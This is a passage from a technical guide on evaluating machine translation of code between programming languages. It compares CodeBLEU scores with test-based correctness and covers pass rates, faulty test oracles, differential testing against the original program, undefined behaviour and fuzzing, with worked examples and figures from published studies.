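The failure counts in the paper's appendix don't match its main table. At `-O0`, for example, the appendix lists 105 compilation errors and 566 successful compilations, which add up to 671 instead of 1,024. The `-O0` and `-O3` figures seem to be swapped in two rows. Exchanging the two compilation error counts (105 and 458) and the two checksum error counts (264 and 202) corrects every total and makes the failures match the main table. The pass counts are the same in both places, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the correlations.

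### Overlap between correct and faulty code

Studies of code generation also find that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlap. *CONCUR* (2026) tested language models on writing concurrent programs, which do several things at once. Correct programs had a somewhat higher median CodeBLEU score (0.536) than incorrect ones, but many incorrect programs scored in the same range and some scored higher. Most models scored between 0.45 and 0.58, and two Mistral models averaged 0.47 to 0.50 despite very low pass rates.

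*CodeJudge* (2024) reports item-level Spearman correlations with correctness on four sets of generated code, ranging from 0.16 to 0.44 for CodeBLEU and from 0.04 to 0.49 for BLEU. Neither metric was consistently better, and one that does moderately well on one set can be almost useless on another. *CodeScore* (2023) found that CodeBLEU's correlation with correctness weakens as programs get longer, which is consistent with the fact that a single wrong token lowers the score less in a longer function.

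Fan and colleagues grouped the translations from most of their translators by whether the translations passed the tests. Among older neural translators, the average CodeBLEU score of passing translations was 15.96 to 28.32 points higher than that of failing ones. Among translators that use large language models, the gap was only 9.51 to 13.25 points.

Fan and colleagues conclude that language models translate more by what a program does and less line by line, so their correct translations can look less like the reference. As in the 2019 study, the older translators' results may also partly reflect how many of their programs didn't compile.

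Even a clear gap can be misleading if some functions are harder than others. Jiao and colleagues sorted functions into four levels of difficulty, from those that need only a few changed keywords to those that need a different algorithm. For CodeT5, a neural model translating Java to C++, both scores fell as the functions got harder:

| Difficulty | CodeBLEU | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|
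| Keywords and other tokens | 94.41 | 90.40% |
| Syntax | 91.47 | 72.80% |
| Library calls | 84.67 | 48.00% |
| Algorithm | 40.87 | 0% |

If an evaluator pools translations of different functions, CodeBLEU will correlate with correctness partly because easy functions get high scores and usually work. That doesn't help anyone decide which of two translations of the same function is right. It's better to compare several translations of each function and count how often the correct ones score higher than the faulty ones.

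Another easy check is a copying baseline. When Jiao and colleagues submitted unchanged Java code as C++, it reached a BLEU score of about 90 on the easiest functions in an existing test set, so a translator that scores 90 on such functions may have achieved very little.

### Does CodeBLEU rank translators by correctness?

Several studies publish both CodeBLEU scores and the share of translations that pass tests, so we can check whether the two measures rank translators alike. They disagree most in Fan and colleagues' August 2026 comparison of 11 techniques. UniTrans, which uses a language model and repairs its translations using tests, had an average computational accuracy of 94.36% on Jiao and colleagues' G-TransEval test set. Two older neural translators, VIM-PT and StructCoder, had accuracies of only 34.30% and 19.25%, but their CodeBLEU scores were close to that of UniTrans.

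StructCoder's average covers fewer languages because it translates only between Java and C#, but UniTrans got at least 96% in both directions. In this study, CodeBLEU scores barely differed between a translator that nearly always worked and one that failed four times out of five.

Three other studies report enough figures to calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* introduces Multisage, a tool that gives a language model extra information about the source program. In *CoTran*, Jana, Jha and colleagues (2023) trained a translator with feedback from compilers and automatically generated tests, and compared it with many others on 1,746 programs. The last row uses Jiao and colleagues' results for the easiest functions in G-TransEval.

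| Translators compared | Direction | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisage study: language models without extra help | C++ to Java | 7 | 0.93 |
| Multisage study: methods of several kinds | C++ to Java | 9 | −0.15 |
| CoTran study: all translators | Java to Python | 18 | 0.80 |
| CoTran study: all translators | Python to Java | 17 | 0.86 |
| CoTran study: five versions of CoTran | Python to Java | 5 | −0.80 |
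| G-TransEval: four neural models | Java to C++ | 4 | −0.80 |

The high correlations come from groups with a wide range of quality. The seven language models passed between 14% and 80% of tasks, and the worst translators in the CoTran study were almost never correct. CodeBLEU can usually separate a very bad translator from a good one, but not always. A rule-based tool called py2java had a CodeBLEU score of 41.56 even though none of its Java compiled, slightly higher than the 41.46 for an adapted version of the language model CodeGPT that got 20.50% of the programs right.

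Comparisons between versions of one tool are less encouraging. The share of correct Python-to-Java translations rose from 40.41% to 48.68% between the first and last versions of CoTran, while CodeBLEU fell from 59.11 to 58.38. A developer who relied on CodeBLEU would have rejected an improvement. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues defended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, among other uses. Five versions are too few to prove a general rule, but they show that this defence does not always hold for code.

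CodeBLEU also has trouble comparing different kinds of translator. In the Multisage study, an older neural translator called TransCoder passed 21.06% of tasks and scored 61.24, while Multisage with a 15-billion-parameter model passed 71.34% and scored 42.88. (The paper's introduction says that Multisage has the higher CodeBLEU score of the two, which its own table contradicts.)

In the Java-to-Python part of the CoTran study, GPT-3.5 was correct most often, at 76.06%, but ranked ninth on CodeBLEU. The eight translators above it had all been trained on programs from the same collection as the references. They had probably learned that collection's style, much as the statistical systems in 2006 had learned the wording of the European Parliament. The G-TransEval result also fits this explanation. CodeBERT and CodeT5, whose training data came from one of the websites that supplied the test functions,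 had the highest CodeBLEU scores and the lowest accuracies of the four models.

Reporting a second overlap score doesn't check the first against correctness. Aljagthami and colleagues say that BLEU reinforces their CodeBLEU ranking of language models. But BLEU is one of CodeBLEU's four parts, and both scores compare the candidate with the same reference, so a translator that happens to share the reference's style scores higher on both.

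### Why averages can work when single scores don't

A translator's average score depends on how often it is correct:

average score = *F* + *p* × *G*

For a given translation system, *F* is the average score of its faulty translations, *p* is the share of its translations that are correct, and *G* is the gap between the average scores of its correct and faulty translations.

Suppose two translators each translate 1,000 functions, and the first gets 90% of them correct while the second gets 70%. For both, faulty translations score 70 points on average and correct ones score 80, a gap similar to those that Fan and colleagues found for language models. The overall averages are then 79 and 77. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the better translator would have the higher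 average more than 99% of the time.

The same scores are poor at identifying faulty translations. A randomly chosen correct translation would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one only 68% of the time. Flagging every translation from the better translator that scores below 75 would catch about 63 of its 100 faulty translations, but would also flag about 332 of its 900 correct ones. About five in six flagged functions would be correct, and about 37 faulty functions would go unflagged. A lower cut-off would flag fewer correct functions but miss more faulty ones.

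The system-level ranking is also fragile, because it relies on *F* and *G* being the same for both translators. A difference of 20 percentage points in correctness changed the average by only 2 CodeBLEU points. If the worse translator's style is closer to the references and adds 3 points to all its scores, its average rises to 80 and it ranks first. Testing more functions wouldn't correct this, because their scores would include the extra 3 points too.

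## How to run translated code on tests with known answers

To find the faulty functions among 10,000 translations, a team can run each one on inputs with known correct outputs. Most researchers take these tests from a published benchmark.

### The procedure

Kowalczuk and colleagues follow these steps in *CodeTransBenchmark*:

1. Run the source programs on the tests and drop those that fail. AVATAR, a collection of contest programs in Java and Python, contained 31 programs that gave wrong answers on its own tests. A faithful translation of one of these would fail too.
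2. Extract the code from the language model's reply, which often includes explanations.
3. Compile the code.
4. Run it on each stored input, with a time limit.
5. Compare each output with the expected one.
6. Count compile failures, crashes, timeouts and wrong outputs separately, because only the wrong outputs are silent errors.

Step 2 can change the results a great deal. When Kowalczuk and colleagues removed only the formatting marks around the code, 23.68% of Codestral's translations passed, and the model ranked second of eight. When they used a more flexible method to extract the code from the same replies, 56.29% passed, and Codestral ranked first by a wide margin.

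Step 5 needs a rule for when two outputs count as equal. Whole numbers and text should match exactly, but decimals need some tolerance because two languages may round the last digit differently. If a function changes a list it receives instead of returning a value, the test has to compare the changed lists.

### Computational accuracy and pass@k

Computational accuracy is the share of translations that give the expected output on every test. A translation that passes 19 of its 20 tests counts as a failure, just like one that doesn't compile.

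Pass@*k* is for translators that make several attempts at each function. It estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If *n* attempts at a function include *c* that pass, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The evaluator averages the result over all functions.

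Suppose 5 of 20 attempts pass. Pass@1 is 5/20, or 25%, but pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or 81%. The translator is still wrong three times out of four, and a user who gets five translations needs a way to tell which one works.

### TransCoder

Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues introduced computational accuracy in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) to evaluate TransCoder, a neural network they trained on GitHub code without paired translations. Their test functions came from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same problems in C++, Java and Python. For each function, they generated ten random inputs, ran both the candidate and the reference translation on them, and used the reference's outputs as the expected answers.

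| Direction | Identical to reference (%) | BLEU | Computational accuracy (%) | Wrong output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 5.4 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 | 18.1 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 | 7.5 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

Lachaux and colleagues conclude that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy, but in these averages the Pearson correlation between them is 0.985, and the six directions rank in the same order on both scores. This is weak evidence in BLEU's favour, since it comes from six averages for one model and mixes three target languages.

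The table shows that a BLEU score is a poor guide to how many translations work. Translations from C++ to Java scored 85.4, but 39% of them failed. Across the four lowest-scoring directions, BLEU differed by only 5.5 points, while accuracy ranged from 24.7% to 44.5%.

Whether TransCoder beats older tools depends on how many translations it is allowed per function. Lachaux and colleagues report that it correctly translated 74.8% of functions from C++ to Java, against 61.0% for a commercial rule-based translator, and 68.7% from Java to Python, against 38.3% for a free one. Those TransCoder figures count a function as correct if any of 25 translations passes. With one translation per function, TransCoder got 60.9% and 35.0%, slightly worse than both tools. It beat both, with 65.1% and 49.0%, when it generated ten translations and only the most probable one was tested.

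### Results in 2026

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested eight open models that are small enough to run on a local machine, and compressed them further to save memory. Their results are therefore well below what the best models can do. These are the figures for four of the models, with timeouts counted as crashes:

| Model | Success (%) | Compile failure (%) | Crash (%) | Wrong output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
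| Codestral | 56.29 | 13.89 | 20.23 | 9.58 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 27.53 | 38.73 | 20.59 | 13.16 |
| Llama 3 | 17.91 | 57.66 | 15.85 | 8.57 |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 3.77 | 76.29 | 7.91 | 12.04 |

Llama 3 produced wrong outputs slightly less often than Codestral overall, but only because so few of Llama 3's programs ran. Among programs that ran to the end, 15% of Codestral's gave a wrong answer, compared with 32% of Llama 3's and 76% of Dolphin-Phi-2's. These percentages are more useful than the overall rates to someone who plans to discard programs that fail to compile or crash.

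Kowalczuk and colleagues then gave some models one chance to repair their failures, which raised Codestral's success rate to 70.33%. When a translation had produced a wrong output, the repair prompt included the failing input and its expected output. The same tests were used to check the repair, so the 70.33% is not comparable with a first-attempt success rate. *BabelCoder* (Rabbi, Saha and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using newly generated tests for repair and keeping the benchmark's own tests for the final score. Its system, which uses GPT-4o, reached an average accuracy of 94.18%.

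Even plain language models now do nearly as well on short functions. Fan and colleagues report average scores on G-TransEval of 92.86% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 93.23% for the much older GPT-3.5. Since these two models score about the same, the benchmark is probably too easy to distinguish between good translators. When so few translations fail, mistakes in the tests can also account for much of the remaining failure rate.

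### Wrong passes

A faulty translation passes if no test input triggers the fault. If a fault affects 5% of inputs and the tests are chosen at random, one test misses it 95% of the time, ten tests miss it 60%, and twenty miss it 36%. CodeNet, a widely used collection of contest programs, has one test per program in the version that both Kowalczuk's and Rabbi's groups used. AVATAR has about 20 tests per program.

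The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. *SUT* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents small tests for individual language features. Its test for C++ division divides 9 by 2, 3 and 4 and expects 4, 3 and 2. This catches a Python translation that uses `/`, since 9 / 2 is 4.5. It doesn't catch one that uses `//`, but adding −9 divided by 2 to the test would, because C++ gives −4 and Python gives −5.

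Random inputs can also make a test too easy. One of TransCoder's test functions checks whether a number written as text is divisible by 13. The correct answer for random letters is nearly always "no", so a candidate that always returns "no" could pass. Lachaux and colleagues therefore alternated between letters, digits, and strings of only 0 and 1, and checked by hand any function that gave the same output for all ten inputs. In *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021), Rozière, Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard by keeping only test suites that caught more than 90% of planted errors.

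EvalPlus was an early attempt to fix weak tests. It corrected some of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, and added more thorough tests. Rabbi and colleagues used those tests to check 35 problems from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, and found that the supposedly correct solutions to four of them failed.

Kowalczuk and colleagues provide the closest evidence for translation. All their models did worse on AVATAR than on CodeNet. Codestral's success rate was 49.66% on AVATAR and 61.31% on CodeNet, a gap of 11.65 points. On AVATAR, wrong outputs were 6.87 points more common, compile failures 5.98 points more common, and crashes 1.20 points less common. The number of tests can't affect whether a program compiles, so AVATAR's programs must also be harder to translate. The extra tests probably explain some of the additional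 wrong outputs, but we can't tell how many from these figures. To find out, an evaluator could score the same translations twice, first with one test per program and then with twenty.

The rule for comparing outputs can also let errors through. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explain-then-Translate*, print a rule from TransCoder's tests for decimal numbers, which they extended to some other outputs. Leaving out two tiny constants that prevent division by zero, it accepts an output if

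| 1 − |expected| ÷ |actual| | < 0.001

The rule ignores signs, so it accepts −7 where the answer is 7. It would pass the faulty Java translation of the clock function on `hour(0, 6)`, where Python returns 6 and Java returns −6. It also accepts 2,001 for 2,000, so it is a poor rule for whole numbers.

Some functions return no value for a test to compare. In the version of TransCoder's data that Rabbi and colleagues used for *BabelCoder*, 33 of 464 functions only print something or change their arguments. A test that checks only return values would pass any translation of these functions that runs without crashing, so Rabbi and colleagues added return statements by hand.

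### Wrong failures

A correct translation can also fail because of the way the evaluator compiles or runs it. In their 2026 study of false failures, Rabbi and colleagues had GPT-4o make 6,164 translations, and about 600 failed. They inspected 150 of the failures by hand and changed only the test setup. If the program then passed, they attributed the failure to the setup.

One common cause was the command used to compile C programs. Many evaluation scripts use something like the first line here, but on many systems a program that calls mathematical functions such as `sqrt` needs the second:

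```text
gcc file.c -o file
gcc file.c -o file -lm
```

Without the `-lm` flag, the build can fail because the linker, which joins a program to the libraries it uses, can't find the math library. Programs that use cryptography or very large integers need similar flags.

Time limits caused other false failures. Some benchmarks apply a limit meant for the source language, such as C++, to a translation in Python or Java. The translation may use the same algorithm and still run out of time because Python is slower or Java takes longer to start. Rabbi and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit for each target language.

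A third cause was faulty test conversion. EvalPlus's tests are in Python, so Rabbi and colleagues had a language model rewrite them for Java. The converted test was wrong in roughly 5–10% of the 164 problems, often because of mismatched types. Giving the model explicit types reduced this to under 1%. The *BabelCoder* system instead uses a fixed program that reads the values in each Python test and writes the Java equivalent, choosing a wider number type where a value would otherwise overflow.

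Rabbi and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 failures were false. If a third were false, GPT-4o's true failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 9.7%.

They also discuss programs that contain the right function but never call it and so print nothing. They treat these as otherwise correct translations that a simple automatic change can fix. But if the source program prints an answer and the translation doesn't, the translation has a semantic error, even if it is easy to fix. An evaluator who applies such fixes should report the pass rate before and after.

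### Errors in the expected answers

Expected outputs are a kind of reference and can be wrong. Tang and colleagues audited TransCoder's validation and test data for C++ to Python and found faults in more than 25% of the about 567 items. In more than 60 programs, the supposedly correct Python version used `/` where C++ integer division requires `//`. Lachaux and colleagues had checked each test script by submitting the reference as the candidate, but this check can't detect a wrong reference because it compares the reference with itself.

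Suppose that, for the earlier midpoint function, the evaluator mistakenly uses candidate A, which returns `(lo + hi) / 2`, as the reference. A translator that makes the same mistake gets a BLEU score of 1 and passes every test. Candidate B, the faithful translation, gets a BLEU score of 0.733 and fails any test in which the sum is odd. For example, it returns 2 for `mid(2, 3)`, but the stored answer is 2.5. Running the code doesn't catch the evaluator's mistake because the BLEU score and the tests both depend on the same faulty program.

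Tang and colleagues found other faults too:

- In more than 40 cases, the test required exact equality between numbers that different library functions may round differently.
- About 12 programs returned a placeholder such as C++'s largest integer, which has no single correct equivalent in Python.
- Seven programs had inputs that made no sense, such as letters for a function that expects digits.
- About five of the C++ source programs were themselves wrong or unusual, for example because a `return` statement was missing.

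After Tang and colleagues corrected the data, GPT-3.5's pass rate rose from 80.8% to 90%. Qi and colleagues separately filtered errors out of the same benchmark and found a similar change. Averaged over all translation directions, GPT-3.5 rose from 84.94% to 92.56%, while TransCoder rose only from 51.70% to 56.11%. The faulty tests had therefore made GPT-3.5's lead over TransCoder look smaller than it was.

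Faulty answers are particularly misleading when a translation method uses the test results to revise its code. Tang and colleagues cite one such method, self-debugging, which scored 92.5% on the uncorrected data, compared with 80.4% for OpenAI's code model Codex. They suspect that some of this gain came from changing faithful translations to match wrong answers, but they couldn't confirm it because they had no score for self-debugging on the corrected data.

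Taking the expected outputs from the source program instead avoids errors in the reference translation.

### Checklist for a published pass rate

1. How many tests does each program have, and do they include negative numbers, empty inputs and other awkward cases?
2. Where did the expected outputs come from, and has anyone audited them?
3. Which programs did the evaluators exclude? From nearly the same set of AVATAR programs in Java, Rabbi and colleagues kept 240 for *BabelCoder*, while Kowalczuk and colleagues kept 222.
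4. Is the figure for one attempt or for the best of several?
5. Could the translator see the scoring tests, or repair its work using their results?
6. Does the study list compile failures, crashes and wrong outputs separately?
7. Does it publish the compile commands, time limits and rule for comparing outputs?
8. Which direction does the figure cover? On G-TransEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 99.25% from C++ to Python but 76.33% from Python to C++.
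9. How many programs did the evaluators test? With 200 programs and a pass rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a 2-point lead means little.
10. Could the model have memorised the answers? Tang and colleagues often got GPT models to reproduce whole programs from TransCoder's test data by giving them only the function's first line.

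## How to compare a translation with the original program by running both

If the source program still runs, it can supply the expected output for any input, so differential testing doesn't need a reference translation or stored answers. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls an executable source program a "particularly useful oracle", but notes that the result covers only the behaviour that the chosen inputs trigger.

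Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, describes an unusually complete version of the procedure, and used it to find defects in the published output of all eleven translators tested. In outline, the evaluator has to:

1. Build the source program and the candidate.
2. Match the types of one language to those of the other, and write code that converts values between them.
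3. Generate inputs.
4. Run both programs on each input, with a time limit.
5. Compare every output: return values, changed arguments, printed text, exit codes and written files.
6. Discard inputs for which the source program's behaviour is undefined.
7. Trace each remaining difference to its cause in the candidate.

### The procedure applied to `mid`

The C++ midpoint function is small enough to show most of these steps. First we compile it into a shared library. `extern "C"` stops the compiler from changing the function's name, so that Python can look it up:

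```cpp
extern "C" int mid(int lo, int hi) {
    return (lo + hi) / 2;
}
```

```text
g++ -shared -fPIC mid.cpp -o libmid.so
```

Python can call the compiled function through its `ctypes` module, so the whole harness fits in a few lines:

```python
import ctypes
original = ctypes.CDLL("./libmid.so").mid
original.argtypes = [ctypes.c_int, ctypes.c_int]

def compare(candidate, inputs):
    for lo, hi in inputs:
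        if not -2**31 <= lo + hi < 2**31:
            continue              # the C++ sum would overflow
        expected = original(lo, hi)
        actual = candidate(lo, hi)
        if type(actual) is not int or actual != expected:
            print((lo, hi), expected, actual)
```

These are the results for three inputs:

| Input | C++ original | Reference (`//`) | A (`/`) | B (`int(… / 2)`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
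| (2, 4) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (−3, 0) | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |

Candidate A returns 3.0 for the first input. In Python `3 == 3.0` is true, so A would pass on this input if the harness checked only equality. The harness also checks the type, because Python accepts 3 as a list index but raises an error for 3.0. A fails on the second input with or without the type check.

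The third input exposes the reference translation, which returns −2 where the C++ returns −1. B agrees with the original on all three inputs.

The harness skips (2147483647, 1) because the sum is one too large for a 32-bit `int`, and signed overflow is undefined in C++. A typical build wraps the sum and returns −1,073,741,824, while B returns 1,073,741,824. This difference isn't an error in B, but it would be if the source program were in Java, which defines the wrapped result.

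### Building both programs

The expected output can depend on how the source program is built. The size of a `long`, for example, varies by platform. Hassnain treats documented GCC and Clang behaviour on 64-bit Linux in such cases as part of the original program's behaviour. Build settings matter for the Rust translation too, because by default an integer overflow stops a debug build but wraps around in a release build. Hassnain used the build settings from each translator's pipeline, then repeated many of the failing runs with the other settings.

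The choice of compiler matters even more for old languages. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) translated COBOL to C and ran the originals using GnuCOBOL, a free compiler. One of their example programs reads two strings and prints "foo" if they are equal. It also prints "foo" if the user enters nothing, because GnuCOBOL gives both variables the same starting value. A bank that wants to preserve what its system does today should build the oracle with the compiler it uses in production.

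The two programs can run separately and exchange text, or one can call the other directly, as in the `mid` harness. Qi and colleagues call translated code from Python through existing libraries, pybind11 for C++ and JPype for Java, so one test script works for several languages.

### Converting values between languages

`ctypes` handles plain integers, but real functions also take structures, lists and pointers. FLOURINE, the tool presented in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), translates C and Go to Rust and passes such values as JSON, a text format that most languages can read and write. Its harness generates an input in Rust, runs the translation on it, and sends the same input as JSON to the original program. The original program returns its output as JSON, and the harness compares the two outputs in Rust.

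Suppose that *M* converts a value from the source language to the target language, and *M*′ converts it back. A translation *p*′ of a program *p* is then correct if, for every input state *s*,

*p*(*s*) = *M*′(*p*′(*M*(*s*)))

A state here includes global variables and everything the arguments point to, so the harness can check functions that return nothing. One example is `add` from a Go graph library, whose only effect in one run was to change the last item in a list from `false` to `true`.

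Eniser and colleagues attribute 52.6% of FLOURINE's failed translations to types that the harness couldn't convert, 40.3% to inputs on which the programs differed, and 7.0% to code that didn't compile. The first group may contain correct translations. GPT-4o, the best of the five models they tested, succeeded on 47.3% of the code samples. If its failures divided in the same way, the harness never checked about 28% of its translations, and its true success rate could be anywhere from 47% to 75%. An evaluator should report unchecked translations separately from failures.

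JSON doesn't work for passing values between the two programs when a library hides a type's contents, as cryptography libraries do with keys. In *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model write converters that use only each library's public functions. For an RSA key, the Go converter exports the key in a standard byte format and the Rust converter rebuilds it from those bytes.

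A faulty converter can make a correct translation fail or an incorrect one pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert sample values from Go to Rust and back before they compare any functions, and reject converters that don't return the original value. This check detects lost information, but it misses opposite mistakes in two converters, for example if one swaps two fields and the other swaps them back.

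### Comparing outputs

Two languages may print the same value differently. *CodeChemist* (2025) converts outputs to a common form so that C++'s `true` matches Python's `True`. This is safe when the harness prints the values. But if the source program writes `true` to a file that another program reads, a translation that writes `True` may contain a real error.

For decimal numbers from four of the translators, Hassnain accepted a result *b* in place of *a* if they differed by at most one millionth of *a*'s size, or by one millionth outright for numbers smaller than 1:

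|*a* − *b*| ≤ 10⁻⁶ × max(1, |*a*|)

Unlike the rule from TransCoder's tests, this one doesn't accept −7 for 7.

Scientific programs often return whole arrays, and *Kaizen* offers three ways to add up the differences. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the max norm is the largest single difference. Suppose that an array has 1,000 numbers. In one translation every number is off by 0.001, perhaps from harmless rounding, and in another a single number is off by 1:

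| Error | L1 | L2 | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers off by 0.001 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| One number off by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L1 is the same in both cases, while the max norm differs by a factor of 1,000. L1 and L2 also grow with the length of the array, so a threshold that suits a small test may be too strict for a large one.

Fixing the random seed often isn't enough to make two programs comparable, because the languages may use different generators. The C standard doesn't specify the numbers that `rand()` returns, so Hassnain didn't count differences caused by replacing it. A better solution is to make both programs read random numbers from the same recorded list, where the code allows it. The harness can also give both programs the same fixed date and time. It should ignore outputs that change on every run, such as the average running time that some of *Kaizen*'s test programs print.

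The comparison also needs rules for crashes and timeouts. Hassnain counts a crash as an error only if the original completes on the same input. *Kaizen* counts any crash in a translation as an error, whatever the original does, which is too strict if the original is supposed to stop with an error on that input. *Kaizen* records a timeout if the translation takes, for example, more than ten times as long as the original, but leaves timeouts out of its analysis of correctness. A timeout might come from an endless loop, which is a semantic error, or from slow code, so it is best to rerun these cases with a longer limit.

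### Undefined behaviour

In `mid`, one comparison is enough to find the inputs that overflow. In a larger C program nobody can list the undefined cases in advance, so Hassnain tests each input on which the programs differ. The difference counts only if the original C program:

- runs without a warning from the address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers, which are compiler options that add checks to a program as it runs, under both GCC and Clang
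- gives the same results at three optimisation levels
- gives the same results whether the `char` type is signed or unsigned.

The second test works because optimisers assume that undefined behaviour never happens, so the output of a program that relies on it may change with the optimisation level. The test can reveal reads of uninitialised memory that the address sanitizer doesn't detect.

These three tests miss some cases. Hassnain excluded two apparent defects by hand, one because the C program read leftover values from memory and the other because it passed an out-of-range value to `atoi`, which converts text to a number. Other exclusions cover values the C standard leaves unspecified and inputs that break a condition in the original program's documentation. Together these rules removed 15 of 180 candidate defects.

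### From a difference to its cause

One wrong line can produce thousands of differences. Hassnain reads the translated source, groups the differences by cause, and counts each group as one defect. The number of failing inputs is a poor measure of how faulty a translation is, because it depends mostly on which inputs the harness tried.

A short failing input makes the cause easier to find. Delta debugging shortens an input automatically by removing pieces and keeping any smaller version that still fails. Entin and colleagues describe a C translation that should read two numbers from a line but stops at the first space, so it never sets the second number. It can still appear to work on "10 2" because of the value already in memory. Delta debugging reduced a failing input to "1", which points to the missing second number.

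Delta debugging can also hide a bug. If a program crashes on "abc" for one reason and on "ab" for another, delta debugging shortens "abc" to "ab", which no longer triggers the first bug. Entin and colleagues therefore give the language model the full inputs for two rounds of repair and the shortened ones only in the last round.

The size of failing inputs may explain why studies disagree about whether they help a model repair its code. In Eniser and colleagues' study, asking the model to translate from scratch worked better than showing it inputs on which its translation had failed. Those inputs were large and random, and the researchers suggested shortening them as future work. When Entin and colleagues shortened the failing inputs, GPT-4o-mini's average pass rate rose from 58.6% to 71.8%.

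### Boundary values

The simplest way to choose inputs is to try values where programs tend to change behaviour. For whole numbers, Hassnain's scripts use the smallest and largest values in the range, numbers one above or below a power of two, and some values in between. They also run command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files that include an empty one, a large one and one with binary data.

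Five values are enough to test `mid`: the smallest `int`, −1, 0, 1 and the largest `int`. They make 25 pairs, 6 of which overflow. On the other 19 pairs, A returns a wrong value 10 times, the reference 6 times and B never.

Larger values would matter if the C++ function took 64-bit numbers. Python's `/` produces a floating-point number, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. If `lo` and `hi` are both 9,007,199,254,740,993, which is 2⁵³ + 1, the midpoint should be that number too, but B returns 9,007,199,254,740,992. Testing with small random numbers would never expose this error, but a list of powers of two plus 1 includes the failing value.

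The number of input combinations grows quickly with the number of arguments. Five values for each of eight arguments make 390,625 inputs. Hassnain's scripts use fewer values per argument for functions with more arguments.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, usually at random, and many fuzzers keep and modify those that reach new parts of the code. FLOURINE uses two existing fuzzers, Bolero and libFuzzer. Eniser and colleagues tried it on 408 samples of 1 to 25 functions each, taken from seven C and Go projects, and accepted a translation if five minutes of fuzzing found no difference. They left out code that uses concurrency, networks or files.

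The fuzzer ran 97% of the lines on average, which Eniser and colleagues take as a sign that the accepted translations are mostly correct. But line coverage is a weak measure of how well a test compares values. For example, the input (2, 4) runs every line of `mid`, yet A passes on it if the harness ignores types.

The fuzzer itself can also fail. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that 31 Rust functions from FLOURINE compiled, but only 10 got through FLOURINE's fuzzing stage because the fuzzer crashed. *RustAssure*'s own checker, which doesn't use fuzzing, found 25 of the 31 equivalent to the originals.

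Random inputs rarely trigger a fault that depends on one exact value. If a translation is wrong only when a 32-bit argument equals 123,456,789, a harness that tries 10,000 random values per second for five minutes has about a 0.07% chance of trying that value. Fuzzers that record the constants in a program's comparisons are much more likely to find this fault, but not when the value is the result of a long calculation.

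### Changing existing inputs

Many programs reject random bytes immediately, so an evaluator may get further by modifying inputs that already work. Entin and colleagues generated 500 variants of the sample input for each of 319 COBOL programs, 100 by each of five methods:

- shuffling values while keeping their types
- shuffling values of mixed types
- changing the white space
- shortening the input and inserting non-printable characters
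- shortening the input and replacing characters of various kinds.

Entin and colleagues score a translator by the average share of variants that its programs pass, which was 71.8% for their best system. Computational accuracy, which requires a program to pass every test, would be zero for every model they tested, because no translation by any of the language-model methods gave the right output on all 500 variants. Since the same translations can get such different scores, a paper that reports "accuracy" needs to define it.

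Some failures come from differences between the languages. For example, a COBOL program can declare that a line holds a digit, one character to ignore, and another digit. A C translation that reads two numbers separated by a space works on "3 4". On "3,4", the COBOL program still reads 3 and 4, but the C version stops at the comma.

Whether that matters depends on what input the program receives in use. Many of the 500 variants are malformed on purpose, and Hassnain's rule would exclude any that break a documented condition. No translation passed, but a user with clean data would probably see fewer errors than that result suggests. The result is still useful to a bank, whose input files may contain decades of irregular records. The variants covered 88% of the statements but only 53% of the branches, so they also left much of the code untested.

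### Changing the source program

Another way to find errors is to rewrite the source program in several ways that don't change what it does, and translate each version. *Kaizen* uses 15 kinds of edit, including renaming variables, reordering declarations, and adding comments, unused variables or code that never runs. It compiles each edited version and runs it on the developers' own inputs to check that the edit did not change what the program does. It then compares each translation with the original program on new inputs.

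One test program, *lif*, simulates neurons that must rest briefly after firing. *Kaizen* added two unused variables just before the line that counts down the resting time. The language model left out both the unused variables and the countdown. The translation still compiled and matched the original on three of the developers' inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 neurons.

*Kaizen*'s fuzzer exposed the fault with a much smaller input of 1,280 neurons and a single time step. The first neuron's value printed as 0.001 instead of 0.000, and the program's tolerance was also 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.002, the harness would have accepted that value.

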